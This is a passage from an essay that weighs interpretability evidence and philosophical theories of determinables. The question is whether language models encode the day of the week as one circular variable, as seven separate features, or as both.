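The last column uses the width Engels and colleagues used in their measurements. At that width the continuous circle does only slightly better than the heptagon, because a band along the edge of the circle contains a fairly long arc. The index therefore separates the heptagon clearly from the one-hot code but barely from a continuous circle.

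A two-dimensional feature with only seven values, such as the day of the week, can never score below 2/7 on the mixture index, because any two points lie on a line. Taken literally, the formula for a mixture counts the weekday heptagon as reducible, since we can rotate the axes so that *b* is zero at two corners and nonzero at the other five. Only a feature with a continuum of values could be strictly irreducible. Engels and colleagues say that continuity would lower the index further but that their softened definition does not require it. By that definition, the weekday feature is irreducible to a degree.

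Neither condition tests whether something is a determinable. Breeds in a one-hot code exclude one another, as determinates should, but the code counts as several features. The separability condition can also divide things that Johnson would have kept together. Latitude and longitude, like the dimensions of colour, cannot occur apart, but their values can be statistically independent.

The scores also depend only on where the points lie, so one feature with seven values would score the same as seven single-valued features that produce the same activations. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and do not involve interventions.

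### Finding the circles without labels

The search for circles relied on grouping similar dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders. Two entries are enough to span a plane, but the autoencoder would then need both to represent most points in that plane, and training penalises it for using many entries at once. Engels and colleagues reasoned that a large autoencoder would instead learn many entries that point in different directions around the plane, each covering a small part of the feature. Neighbouring entries would then be similar enough for a clustering program to group them.

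The first test used artificial data. When an autoencoder with ten entries was trained on points from a single circle, the entries spread out around it, with no natural choice of directions. When the data contained two circles in separate planes, clustering the entries recovered both circles almost exactly.

For GPT-2, they sorted about 25,000 dictionary entries from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of them by eye. The clusters included circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two indices, days of the week came ninth, years fifteenth and months twenty-eighth. A different combination put days eighth but months 105th.

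For Mistral 7B, they worked with 65,536 entries at layer 8. They linked each entry to the two most similar ones, removed the weak links, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000. The days and months appeared again, along with words they had not been looking for. "Weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. But they found no other obviously irreducible features in Mistral, and could not tell whether such features are rare or the method misses them.

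Finding the days together in one cluster is better evidence for a single feature than fitting a circle to seven chosen words, because the autoencoder and the clustering program received no information about which words were days. The cluster is weaker evidence that the feature has no parts, since the method groups entries by similarity, and seven separate features with overlapping directions could also end up in one cluster.

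In a 2024 note for Anthropic, Chris Olah suggests a reason we might speak of one feature here. Each point on a feature's curve defines a ray from the origin, and each ray has a fixed meaning. We could call each ray a one-dimensional feature, but a continuous circle would then contain infinitely many, with no reason to prefer any particular set. The artificial circle was continuous, so the autoencoder's ten directions were arbitrary. The days of the week have seven obvious rays, so this reason is weaker for them.

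### Changing the day inside the model

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts that ended in phrases such as "Two days from Monday is". With seven starting days and one to seven days to add, there were 49 problems. Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. On a similar task with months, Llama answered 143 of 144 correctly and Mistral answered 125. Both models did very badly when the same kind of problem was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

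GPT-2 has the weekday circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday problems right, about as many as guessing among seven days would give. The presence of a circle in a model therefore does not show that the model can calculate with it.

Mistral failed all seven problems in which the number of days to add was seven. Adding seven days corresponds to a full turn of the circle, which ends at the starting day, so a model that rotated the circle accurately should have solved these problems at least as often as the others.

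For the interventions, Engels and colleagues worked with the activation at the name of the starting day. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They collected this activation for all the prompts and found the five directions in which it varied most.
2. Within those five dimensions, they fitted a linear map to a plane, so that each day landed as close as possible to its proper place on a circle of radius 1. For day number *k*, counting from zero, that place is (cos(2π*k*/7), sin(2π*k*/7)).
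3. They picked a different day and put its exact point on the circle into the activation. They set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts.
4. They let the model finish, and compared its scores for the original answer and for the answer that the new day would give.

In symbols, the new activation is

*x** = *x̄* + *W*ᵀ*P*⁺(*t* − *PWx̄*),

where *x̄* is the average activation, *W* picks out the five directions, *P* maps them to the plane, *P*⁺ reverses that map as nearly as possible, and *t* is the target point on the circle. The average contains no information about which day the prompt mentioned. After the intervention, the only such information at that word is therefore the pair of numbers in *t*.

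There were 294 such interventions for the days of the week, six for each problem. In the early layers, they changed the models' scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. They usually worked better than replacing all five dimensions and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. From about layer 15, they had less effect, because by then the models were copying the day to the last word of the prompt.

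The plane that the clustering method found also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it shifted the scores by an average of 2.01 in favour of the new answer, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted to the prompts at that layer. When Engels and colleagues used the two planes two layers earlier, the clustering plane still shifted the scores by 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

These results show that two coordinates can carry enough information about the day for the model to use, but not that the model normally relies on those two alone. Engels and colleagues removed the rest of the activation because it might hold a second copy of the day, and the model could use such a copy when it is left in place.

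They next tried positions that no day occupies. In layer 5 of Mistral, they moved the activation through 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded the model's top answer at each one. They concluded that the angle encodes the day, which fits the distinction between presence and value.

Seven separate detectors could give the same result, though. Suppose each detector measures how far the activation extends in its own direction, and the largest measurement determines the answer. At radius *r* and angle θ, the detector for a day at angle φ measures *r* cos(θ − φ). Changing *r* scales all seven measurements equally, so which one is largest depends only on the angle. A map of preferred answers would therefore consist of seven wedges whether the circle encodes one variable or the model uses seven detectors.

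Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved a model's answers smoothly from day to day along a fitted curve. Both findings are evidence that the variable is continuous, but Gupta and colleagues dispute that interpretation.

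### Does the model add on the circle?

Engels and colleagues called the circle the fundamental unit of computation for these tasks. Their interventions show that the starting day can enter the calculation from the circle, but not how the model adds two days to Monday. They also took Mistral's activations at the last word of the prompt and removed everything that the starting day or the number of days could explain on its own. A clear circle for the answer remained at layer 25. They suggested the model might be using a trigonometric method known from small networks trained only on modular addition. In the simplest version, called the "clock", the network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles.

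Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B instead converts the day to a number, adds in the ordinary way, and converts the sum back to a day. If Monday is 1, "three days after Friday" becomes 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 becomes Monday. Rotating Friday by three steps would also give Monday, but without producing the number 8. On a circle of seven days, 8 and 1 are the same point, so a model that represents them differently must be using something other than the weekday circle.

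The model's mistakes gave Feucht and colleagues one reason for suspicion. They asked about days, months and hours, with additions of up to twice the length of the cycle. For months, the model was always right when the sum was at most 12, as in "three months after June", but only 55% of the time when the sum passed December. For days of the week, counting Monday as the first, the figures were 95% and 65%. Rotation around a circle has no such boundary. The larger additions account for part of the gap, but even when the addition was no longer than one cycle, most errors came from problems that passed the end of the cycle. In Johnson's terms, the model was treating the days less like a cyclic series than like one with a beginning and an end.

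To locate the calculation, they looked for small subspaces of the activation whose contents they could swap between prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for two months after April and another for six months after October. If a subspace holds the starting month, copying its contents from the second prompt to the first should make the model answer December, which is two months after October. They trained the method on some pairs of prompts and tested it on others.

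Feucht and colleagues tried such swaps in layer 18, at the last word of the weekday prompts. One part of each layer moves information between words, and the other, a block of neurons, processes each word separately. Just before layer 18's block of neurons, they could replace the starting day with 98.7% accuracy and the number of days to add with 98.5% accuracy. Just after it, they could no longer replace either one cleanly, but they could replace the answer with 98.3% accuracy. The addition therefore seems to happen in that block.

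They then looked for the circle, using the method of Engels and colleagues. They found it at the name of the starting day in every part of the model they examined. At the last word, where the model does the adding, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had appeared.

The most direct evidence for ordinary addition came from copying activations between different tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February, the second month, because 14 is two more than 12. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" to an addition problem, tended to make it answer 14. Copying in this direction produced the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never produced a month. Two questions with the same answer could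 give different sums, such as 9 and 21 for September, which a circle of twelve months could not distinguish.

The model also appeared to add correctly in many problems that it got wrong. In 63% of the months questions it answered wrongly, copying the activation into an addition problem revealed the right sum. For example, the model could reach 30 for "twenty months after October" and then fail to turn 30 into June.

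Circles do take part in this addition, but they don't have seven positions, one for each day of the week. Llama represents a number *n* by its angle, 2π*n*/*T*, on several circles at once, where *T* is the number of steps in a full turn. For days of the week, the relevant circles have 2, 5 and 10 steps. The number 8 is eight-tenths of the way round the ten-step circle, three-fifths of the way round the five-step circle, and at the starting point of the two-step circle. The number 1 has a different position on all three.

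Feucht and colleagues fitted these circles to addition problems and used them to change the model's answers about days, months and hours. This worked on average, but they had to make the circular components ten times their normal size, and results varied greatly between prompts. They inferred that the circles alone do not fully control the later layers.

They also traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18. On weekday problems that added one to seven days, the model was normally right 91.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 40.8% when those 28 neurons were set to zero, but was 89.8% when only the layer's other neurons were set to zero. Guessing would give 14.3%, so the model had some way of answering without the 28, but they evidently account for most of what that layer contributes to accuracy.

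*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, by Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), provides further evidence, though only for months. It extends the task to much larger additions, on which Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.3%. Ordinary training on the right answers raised this to 71.9% and made the circles with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 steps much more regular, while circles with other numbers of steps hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the model already used base 10 and training improved that method.

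Todd and colleagues then trained the model only to make its circles for the starting month and the number of months more regular, without showing it any answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, but when they copied the more regular circles into the original model, it scored 37.3%. Training had evidently changed something else the model needed, so the rise in accuracy does not show that more regular circles were enough to correct its arithmetic.

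### What the objection leaves standing

The two sets of interventions are compatible because they concern different places in the model. Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the day at the word that names it, in layers before the model copies the day to the last word. Feucht and colleagues studied the last word, where the model combines the day with the number to add. Llama plausibly stores the starting day on the weekday circle, converts it to a number, adds in base 10, and later places the answer on a weekday circle again.

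If so, the circle supplies the starting day but does not do the addition, and calling it the fundamental unit of computation overstates its role in Llama. It is unclear whether the same is true of Mistral. Mistral's failure to add seven days suggests that it doesn't simply rotate the circle, but Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B and warned against assuming that other models work the same way.

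The evidence is also least clear for days of the week. January behaves as month 1, but the researchers found no consistent numbering for the days. When they copied activations between weekday and addition problems, Monday behaved like 5. When they steered the model with the base-10 circles, the results were most consistent if Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although they are confident that it uses the same 28 neurons. They also did not study how the model converts a sum such as 8 back to a day, so a later step could still use the weekday circle.

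The objection is weaker against the claim that the circle encodes one variable, because a variable doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. A spreadsheet can store a date in one cell and calculate with it elsewhere, and the cell still holds one variable. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, the starting day behaved much like the contents of such a cell. When they replaced one day with another in the same eight-dimensional subspace and left the number of days to add unchanged, the model almost always gave the correct answer for the new day.

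Seven separate features could also produce that result, if each one supplied its own number to the addition and only one was active at a time. The swaps show that the days play the same role in the calculation, but because each swap replaces one complete day with another, they don't test what the model would do if two of the supposed features were active together.

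## The case that it encodes seven separate properties

On the opposing view, the network has seven weekday features, each with its own direction, and no part of it corresponds to the day of the week in general. The circle is a side effect of the angles between the seven directions.

This view requires fewer assumptions. A language model has to distinguish tens of thousands of words, and the names of the days are seven of them. If the model has one feature for "piano" and another for "Norway", seven more features of the same kind need no special explanation, whereas a circular variable would need one.

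*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes presence-coding features from value-coding features. An activation contains a presence-coding feature if a linear classifier can recover a yes-or-no property from it, such as whether a word is "cat". The classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers for each alternative and picks the alternative with the highest sum. An activation contains a value-coding feature if a single weighted sum of its numbers approximates a real-valued variable, such as a coordinate on a map.

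The weekday heptagon meets both definitions. Seven sets of weights, each pointing at one corner, always identify the right day, and two other weighted sums give the sine and cosine of the day's angle. The case for seven features therefore needs support from something other than decoding.

### What autoencoders find

Sparse autoencoders return entries that look much like seven weekday features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how these tools handle concepts whose values form a curve or surface, including days, years, colours and temperatures. They distinguished two ways in which a dictionary could cover such a shape:

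- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of entries rebuilds every point on the shape, and only their strengths change from point to point.
- **Tiling:** different entries cover different parts of the shape. The parts may hardly overlap, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, or many redundant entries may overlap, which they call dilution.

They first tried artificial data that combined known shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four entries at a time. When it could use more, redundant entries became active, causing dilution.

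Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens. The dictionaries had 8 or 16 times as many entries as the activation had dimensions, and the target number of active entries was 64, 128 or 256. They analysed only the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. For each concept, they chose entries one at a time, always taking the one that explained most of what remained. The reconstruction kept improving well after they had chosen more entries than the number of dimensions the shape occupied. None of the autoencoders had captured the shapes compactly, and they classed the result as dilution.

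For days of the week, they sampled points from the three-dimensional space in which the weekday activations varied most, and coloured each point by the dictionary entry most active there. The space divided into regions that corresponded to particular days. For calendar years, many of the entries were less closely tied to a single region. Some responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

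If the network had a Monday feature, we would expect an entry that responds only to Monday. A single circular variable could produce the same entry, because an autoencoder has to cover a circle with several directions. The borders between the days also depended on the kind of autoencoder. On the same activations, one kind divided the space by angle and another used straight cuts. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that researchers should interpret groups of entries together, and that single entries give only a narrow view of the concept.

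They grouped entries using an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. It estimates how strongly each pair of entries tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after accounting for how common each entry is and for the influence of the others. Strong exclusion indicates a shattered shape. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, these estimates grouped the entries correctly, but the similarity of the entries' directions did not. Engels and colleagues had used similarity of direction to find the weekday circle, so their search could have missed other families of this kind.

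Seven separate features would also have to be mutually exclusive to behave like determinates. But an autoencoder's sparsity penalty discourages two neighbouring entries from being active at once, so exclusion between dictionary entries is poor evidence of exclusion between features in the network. Measurements on the network itself are better evidence, and Gupta and colleagues found seven regions, one around each day, in which small changes to an activation have unusually little effect on later layers.

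### Whether only the specific properties are real

The philosopher David Armstrong defended a comparable view of properties in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing in 1978 that "all universals must be determinate". A universal is a property that is literally the same in everything that has it. Being exactly 2 kg is a good candidate because any two things with that property are exactly alike in mass, but redness is a poor one because two red things can differ in shade. Similarly, any two Mondays are exactly alike in their day of the week, while a Monday and a Thursday each have a day of the week but not the same one.

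On this view, a thing counts as coloured because it has some exact shade, and needs no additional property of being coloured. In the same way, 7 December 2026 falls on a day of the week because it is a Monday.

Armstrong did not hold this position consistently. According to Meinertsen, he rejected determinables entirely in 1978, had doubts in 1983, and in 1997 accepted some of them for laws of nature that relate quantities. Massin (2013), in *Determinables and Brute Similarities*, adds that Armstrong returned to his original view in 2010.

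Armstrong's argument is about which properties the world contains, so it does not transfer directly to networks. We have to find out by experiment whether a network has a mechanism that handles all seven days alike. Such a mechanism would be as specific a physical thing as any other, even if day of the week were not a universal. But we can still apply his idea that a general description can be true when only specific properties are present. If a network had seven weekday features and nothing else, it would still be true that it represented a day of the week whenever one of them was present.

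Other philosophers accept that determinables exist but identify each one with the disjunction of its determinates. This explains two of the principles listed earlier. Anything that has a disjunctive property must have one of the alternatives, which gives requisite determination, and anything that has one of the alternatives has the disjunction, which gives determinable inheritance. Determinate incompatibility does not follow, so these philosophers have to add it separately.

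The same is true of a network with seven features. If we define "weekday" as the presence of at least one of them, two of the principles hold by definition, but something else must still cause one day to exclude another.

Days of the week are an easier case for this view than colours. The philosopher Gideon Rosen objected that someone can understand the word "blue" without any idea of cerulean, which would be strange if blue were a disjunction that included cerulean. It is much harder to imagine a language model that has learned about days of the week but never come across Thursday.

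Armstrong would also have rejected the disjunction. If one thing has property P but lacks Q, and another has Q but lacks P, he thought it "laughable" to conclude that they are alike because both are "P or Q". Some philosophers object instead that a determinable would cause nothing beyond what its determinates already cause, but this objection applies equally to a network that has both kinds of feature.

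### What makes the days alike

Armstrong's remark points to the main objection to disjunctions. Something has to explain why the seven days form a natural group and "yellow or angry" does not. The disjunction can't explain this, because both cases have the same logical form. Meinertsen gives the example of one object at 31 degrees and another at 250. Both have the property of being at 31 or 250 degrees, but that isn't why they resemble each other.

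Louise Antony replied that the members of a disjunction can have something real in common. "Cow or bull" is a disjunction in English, but German speakers can call both *Kuh*, and both animals belong to the same species. Meinertsen answered that the species unites them, not the disjunction. Likewise, if being days of the week is what unites Monday and Tuesday, we are back to the determinable that the disjunction was supposed to replace.

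Armstrong's solution was that properties resemble each other by sharing parts. In *Universals*, he points out that anything with a mass of 5 kg consists of a 4 kg part and a 1 kg part. Being 5 kg therefore closely resembles being 4 kg, because the 4 kg part makes up most of the whole. This also explains why nothing can have both masses at once, since a 4 kg object can be only part of a 5 kg one.

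The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Evan Fales's objection that this works only for determinates that form a line. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle. If Monday had one part, Tuesday had that part and another, and so on up to seven parts for Sunday, then Sunday and Monday would be the least similar days, although they are neighbours.

We can get round this for a cycle if the days overlap without containing one another. Suppose there are seven simple properties, A to G, and each day has three of them:

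| Day | Properties |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Tuesday | B, C, D |
| Wednesday | C, D, E |
| Thursday | D, E, F |
| Friday | E, F, G |
| Saturday | F, G, A |
| Sunday | G, A, B |

Neighbouring days share two properties, days two apart share one, and days three apart share none. Armstrong used a similar chain of overlapping properties, though his did not close into a loop, to explain how different games can all be games. A network could use a code like this, in which every feature is either on or off and the days still form a ring. But none of the seven features would be specific to Monday, so the code supports the view that the features are discrete but not the view that each day has its own.

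Massin instead accepts that some similarities have no further source. On this view, a determinable is the largest disjunction whose members are all imperfectly similar, and each pair is similar because of what the two members are as wholes. Red and orange are alike simply because one is red and the other is orange. We can't divide red into a part that makes it a colour and a part that makes it red, since nothing of red would be left if we took away its being a colour.

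To support this, Massin considers what would follow if determinates did have a common part. Suppose every colour consisted of the same colour ingredient and a second ingredient completely unlike that of any other colour. Every pair of colours would then share exactly the same thing, so green could not be more like yellow than like red.

Suppose a network's activation for each day is the sum of a "weekday" arrow, the same for all seven days, and a day-specific arrow of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Subtracting one day from another cancels the weekday arrow, so every pair of days is the same distance apart, about 1.41. Whether the days form a ring therefore depends on how their day-specific arrows are related, not on whether they share a weekday arrow.

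Armstrong regarded unexplained resemblance as a fall-back position. It is less of a problem in a network, because we can ask how training made some activations more similar than others.

### Why separate features might form a circle

One explanation is that words for nearby times occur in similar texts. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, developed it for word embeddings, in which every word has one fixed list of numbers whatever sentence it is in. For each pair of words *i* and *j*, they compared the probability of finding the two close together, *P*ᵢⱼ, with the probability we would expect if the words were unrelated, *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ:

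*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

Each entry in the table is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance predicts. Earlier work had shown that training encodes the table's strongest patterns in the embeddings. Karkada and colleagues proved that if the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, those patterns are waves with a whole number of cycles per year. The cosine and sine waves with one cycle per year together place the months on a circle.

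The months formed this circle in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model. They still formed it when Karkada and colleagues deleted the table's entries for pairs of months and used embeddings with only 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. Their explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so relations to these words are enough to put the months in order. A handful of strongly seasonal words was sufficient, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

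Words such as "weekend" and "office" might do the same for the days of the week. In that case, the single variable behind the circle would be the time when the events in the text took place. An embedding model has no separate mechanism for that variable. It gives each word its own list of numbers, and the lists form a circle because the words appear in texts about different times.

Prieto and colleagues provide an even clearer case, because they chose the features themselves. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded only whether each word appeared in a given stretch of text. "January" was therefore one yes-or-no feature and "February" was another. They then trained an autoencoder to compress these 10,000 features into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and to recover them with the formula

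*f̂* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wf* + *b*),

where *f* is the list of zeros and ones, *W* holds one direction for each word, and *b* is a list of constants.

With *m* = 1,000, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. January appears in texts with February and December more often than with August, and the autoencoder can use such correlations to save space. If the directions for two related words overlap, the presence of one counts as evidence for the other, so "December" helps the autoencoder recover "Christmas".

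The autoencoder kept the months apart despite the circle. A linear decoder could recover the individual months with an *R*² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. A lot of information about the months must therefore have been outside the plane of the circle, because two dimensions can't hold twelve independent yes-or-no answers.

The circle also depended on having few dimensions. As *m* grew, the months' directions moved closer to right angles with one another and the ring disappeared, while the first ten Roman numerals stayed in order up to larger values of *m*. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the features lay in a ring. With six to ten, they formed pairs that pointed in opposite directions, and with twelve, each had its own dimension. The features were the same throughout, so whether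 they formed a ring can't have depended on whether they were really one variable.

This is the strongest evidence that separate features can produce a circle, though it comes from a much simpler system than a language model. It also helps the seven-feature view answer the objection about resemblance. The activations for Monday and Tuesday would be alike because of the texts the words appear in, without the network needing a general weekday feature. We might still have to mention days of the week to explain the pattern in those texts, but we would mean the days in the calendar rather than a feature in the network.

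Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by asking whether the arrangement follows from features that occur together. They trained one network to add numbers on a cycle and another to give the relative directions of American cities. Neither network's training data contained correlations that would have put the numbers or cities in order, but the first network still formed circles and the second a map. When they kept only the map coordinates in the second network, its accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates instead, it fell to 22%. These networks had evidently learned real-valued variables because they needed them for the task.

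The test is inconclusive for days of the week. The names of the days presumably occur together in patterns that follow the calendar, which favours separate features. But language models also have to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, which favours learning a variable.

### A circle and a one-hot code as two extremes

The same mathematics describes all the arrangements so far, from a flat circle to seven directions at right angles. We number the days from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, take the average activation for each day, and subtract the mean of all seven. This removes anything the seven averages have in common, such as the weekday arrow in the example above.

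Suppose the similarity between two days, measured by the dot product of their centred activations, depends only on how many days apart they are, counted the shorter way round. It can then take only four values: *g*₀ for a day with itself, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and *g*₃ for days one, two and three apart. In a seven-by-seven table of these similarities, each row is the row above shifted by one place.

If we multiply such a table by a wave, cos(2π*kj*/7) for day *j*, the result is the same wave multiplied by a constant:

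λₖ = *g*₀ + 2*g*₁cos(2π*k*/7) + 2*g*₂cos(4π*k*/7) + 2*g*₃cos(6π*k*/7)

The matching sine wave has the same constant, so each frequency *k* gives two directions, which make a plane. Frequency 0 is a constant, so subtracting the mean removed it. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat 3, 2 and 1, because their waves take the same values at the seven days, except that the sines change sign. The three remaining planes account for everything, because seven centred points can occupy at most six dimensions.

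In the plane with frequency *k*, day *j* is at

*r*ₖ(cos(2π*kj*/7), sin(2π*kj*/7)), where *r*ₖ = √(2λₖ/7).

Any code with this symmetry therefore consists of three circles, and only their radii can vary. The order of the days differs from circle to circle:

- **Frequency 1:** each day is 51.4 degrees from the day before, which gives the calendar order.
- **Frequency 2:** the step is 102.9 degrees, and the order is Sunday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday.
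- **Frequency 3:** the step is 154.3 degrees, and the order is Sunday, Friday, Wednesday, Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday.

The distance between two days that are *d* days apart follows from the radii:

distance² = 2*r*₁²(1 − cos(2π*d*/7)) + 2*r*₂²(1 − cos(4π*d*/7)) + 2*r*₃²(1 − cos(6π*d*/7))

A flat heptagon uses only frequency 1, while a one-hot code, with seven unit vectors at right angles to each other, uses all three frequencies equally. After we subtract the mean, *g*₀ is 6/7 and the other three values are −1/7, so every λₖ is 1 and every *r*ₖ² is 2/7. For any two different days, the three cosines in the distance formula add up to −1/2, so the squared distance is always 2 × 2/7 × 3.5 = 2.

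The table compares these two codes with two others. In one, the similarity between two days halves with each extra day between them, counting both ways round the week and any number of full turns. In the other, each day has three of the properties A to G. The last three columns give each frequency's share of the total variation between days.

| Code | One day apart | Two days apart | Three days apart | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 |
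|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat heptagon, radius 1 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three properties out of seven | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Similarity halves each day | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| One-hot | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The overall size of a code is arbitrary, so the ratios between distances matter more than the distances themselves. On the heptagon, days three apart are 2.25 times as far from each other as neighbouring days are, while in the one-hot code they are no further apart than neighbours.

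We can turn the one-hot code into the heptagon gradually by shrinking the circles for frequencies 2 and 3. The seven days stay distinct throughout, so a classifier could always pick out the right one, and at no point must the seven features have become one variable. But we lose the ability to recognise combinations. Monday and Wednesday together look different from Tuesday in a one-hot code, whereas on the flat heptagon the arrows for Monday and Wednesday add up to an arrow that points exactly at Tuesday and is 1.25 times as long. Seven features confined to a plane could not vary independently, as seven unrelated properties can.

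Karkada and colleagues found that in real text the association between months, and between years, fell off roughly exponentially with distance. The code in which similarity halves each day is a discrete version of this pattern. If the fall-off is more gradual, frequency 1 takes a larger share, but with seven days that share never exceeds about 66%. A flat circle would require something else, such as having only enough dimensions for the strongest waves. This agrees with what Prieto and colleagues saw when they varied the size of their autoencoder.

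### What a measured spectrum would show

Researchers can measure the three shares, which together make up the spectrum of the code. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured them for the months of the year, using embeddings derived from 17 million words of Wikipedia. The four strongest components formed two pairs, with frequencies 1 and 2. The typical step between successive months was 31 degrees in the frequency-1 plane and 66 degrees in the frequency-2 plane, close to the 30 and 60 degrees of perfect symmetry. If we plot the frequency-1 circle with one frequency-2 wave as its height, the ring rises and falls twice, like the edge of a Pringle crisp.

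The weekday ring that Modell and colleagues plotted for Mistral 7B also rose and fell in a third dimension, so it probably contained some frequency 2 or 3 as well. It therefore probably lies between a flat circle and a one-hot code. It won't fit the formulas exactly, because the symmetry is only approximate. Neighbouring days in Llama are not quite evenly spaced, and Saturday and Sunday probably appear in different contexts from the other five days.

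A large share for frequency 1 would show that the activations reflect the order of the calendar, and equal shares would show that they don't. We couldn't infer the number of features from either result. A single variable could take seven values that are equally different from one another, and seven separate features could form an almost perfect circle if training left little room for them.

The spectrum also depends only on the seven days. A wave that completes eight cycles in a week has the same values at those seven points as one that completes a single cycle, so we can't infer from the shares what the network does elsewhere on the circle. We can't infer from them which planes later layers use, either.

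Different sets of features can also produce the same intermediate spectrum. If a network had a ring of radius 1 and, in other dimensions, a one-hot code for the same days, frequency 1 would have a 69% share and the other two frequencies would have 15% each. Seven overlapping directions with no separate ring could produce exactly the same distances.

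## The case that it encodes both

If day of the week is a determinable, we don't have to choose between one variable and seven properties, although the two cases so far assume that we do. A determinable has determinates by definition, so a network can't represent the day of the week as a variable without representing Monday and the other days as its values. In the same way, a traffic light can't be coloured without being red or some other specific colour.

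Having only seven values doesn't prevent day of the week from being a determinable. Johnson allowed for discrete cyclic series, and in Funkhouser's model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a determination dimension can have a discrete or a continuous range of values. Johansson disagreed in 2000, holding that any two determinates of one determinable can be continuously connected, as red is to yellow through the shades of orange. Seven isolated days would fail that requirement. But Johansson used continuity to explain why colours belong together and shapes don't belong with them, and a chain of discrete steps can also explain why days belong together. We can get from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, but no chain of days leads from Monday to a colour.

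### Two readers of the same seven points

Suppose again that the seven days are evenly spaced on a flat circle of radius 1, with Sunday at 0 degrees. Here, a reader is any later part of the network that computes something from this activation.

One possible reader detects Monday. It multiplies the matching coordinates of the activation and Monday's direction, (0.62, 0.78), and adds the results. For arrows of length 1, this sum is the cosine of the angle between them. The reader becomes active if the sum is above 0.8.

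| Day | Product with Monday's direction | Monday reader | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 0.62 | Inactive | 0° |
| Monday | 1.00 | Active | 51.4° |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | Inactive | 102.9° |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | Inactive | 154.3° |
| Thursday | −0.90 | Inactive | 205.7° |
| Friday | −0.90 | Inactive | 257.1° |
| Saturday | −0.22 | Inactive | 308.6° |

A neuron could detect Monday by computing ReLU(*x*·*m* − 0.8), where *x* is the activation and *m* is Monday's direction. Its output is 0.2 for Monday and zero for every other day. Six more neurons of the same design could each detect one of the other days.

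Another reader could use the angle in the last column, which gives the day as the value of a variable, and apply one rule to all seven days. To find the next day, for example, it would turn the arrow by 51.4 degrees, which takes (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (0.62*x*₁ − 0.78*x*₂, 0.78*x*₁ + 0.62*x*₂). Llama doesn't seem to add days this way, but a network could.

Both readers can use the same seven points without changing them, so the points can serve as one variable and as seven properties at once.

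The example doesn't depend on perfect spacing. The smallest gap between neighbouring days that Gupta and colleagues reported for Llama-3.1-8B was 44.3 degrees. If all seven days were equally far from the centre, the product at that gap would be 0.72, which is still below the threshold.

Differences in presence are more of a problem. Doubling the presence raises the product for Tuesday to 1.25, so the Monday reader activates by mistake. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, the reader works only when the presence is between 0.8 and 1.28.

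The cone that Engels and colleagues found suggests a solution, because it has a separate direction for intensity. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate, *h*, equal to the presence. The Monday reader can then compare *x*·*m* with 0.8*h* instead of a fixed number. At presence *r*, the difference is 0.2*r* for Monday and −0.18*r* for its neighbours, so the reader gives the right answer at any presence.

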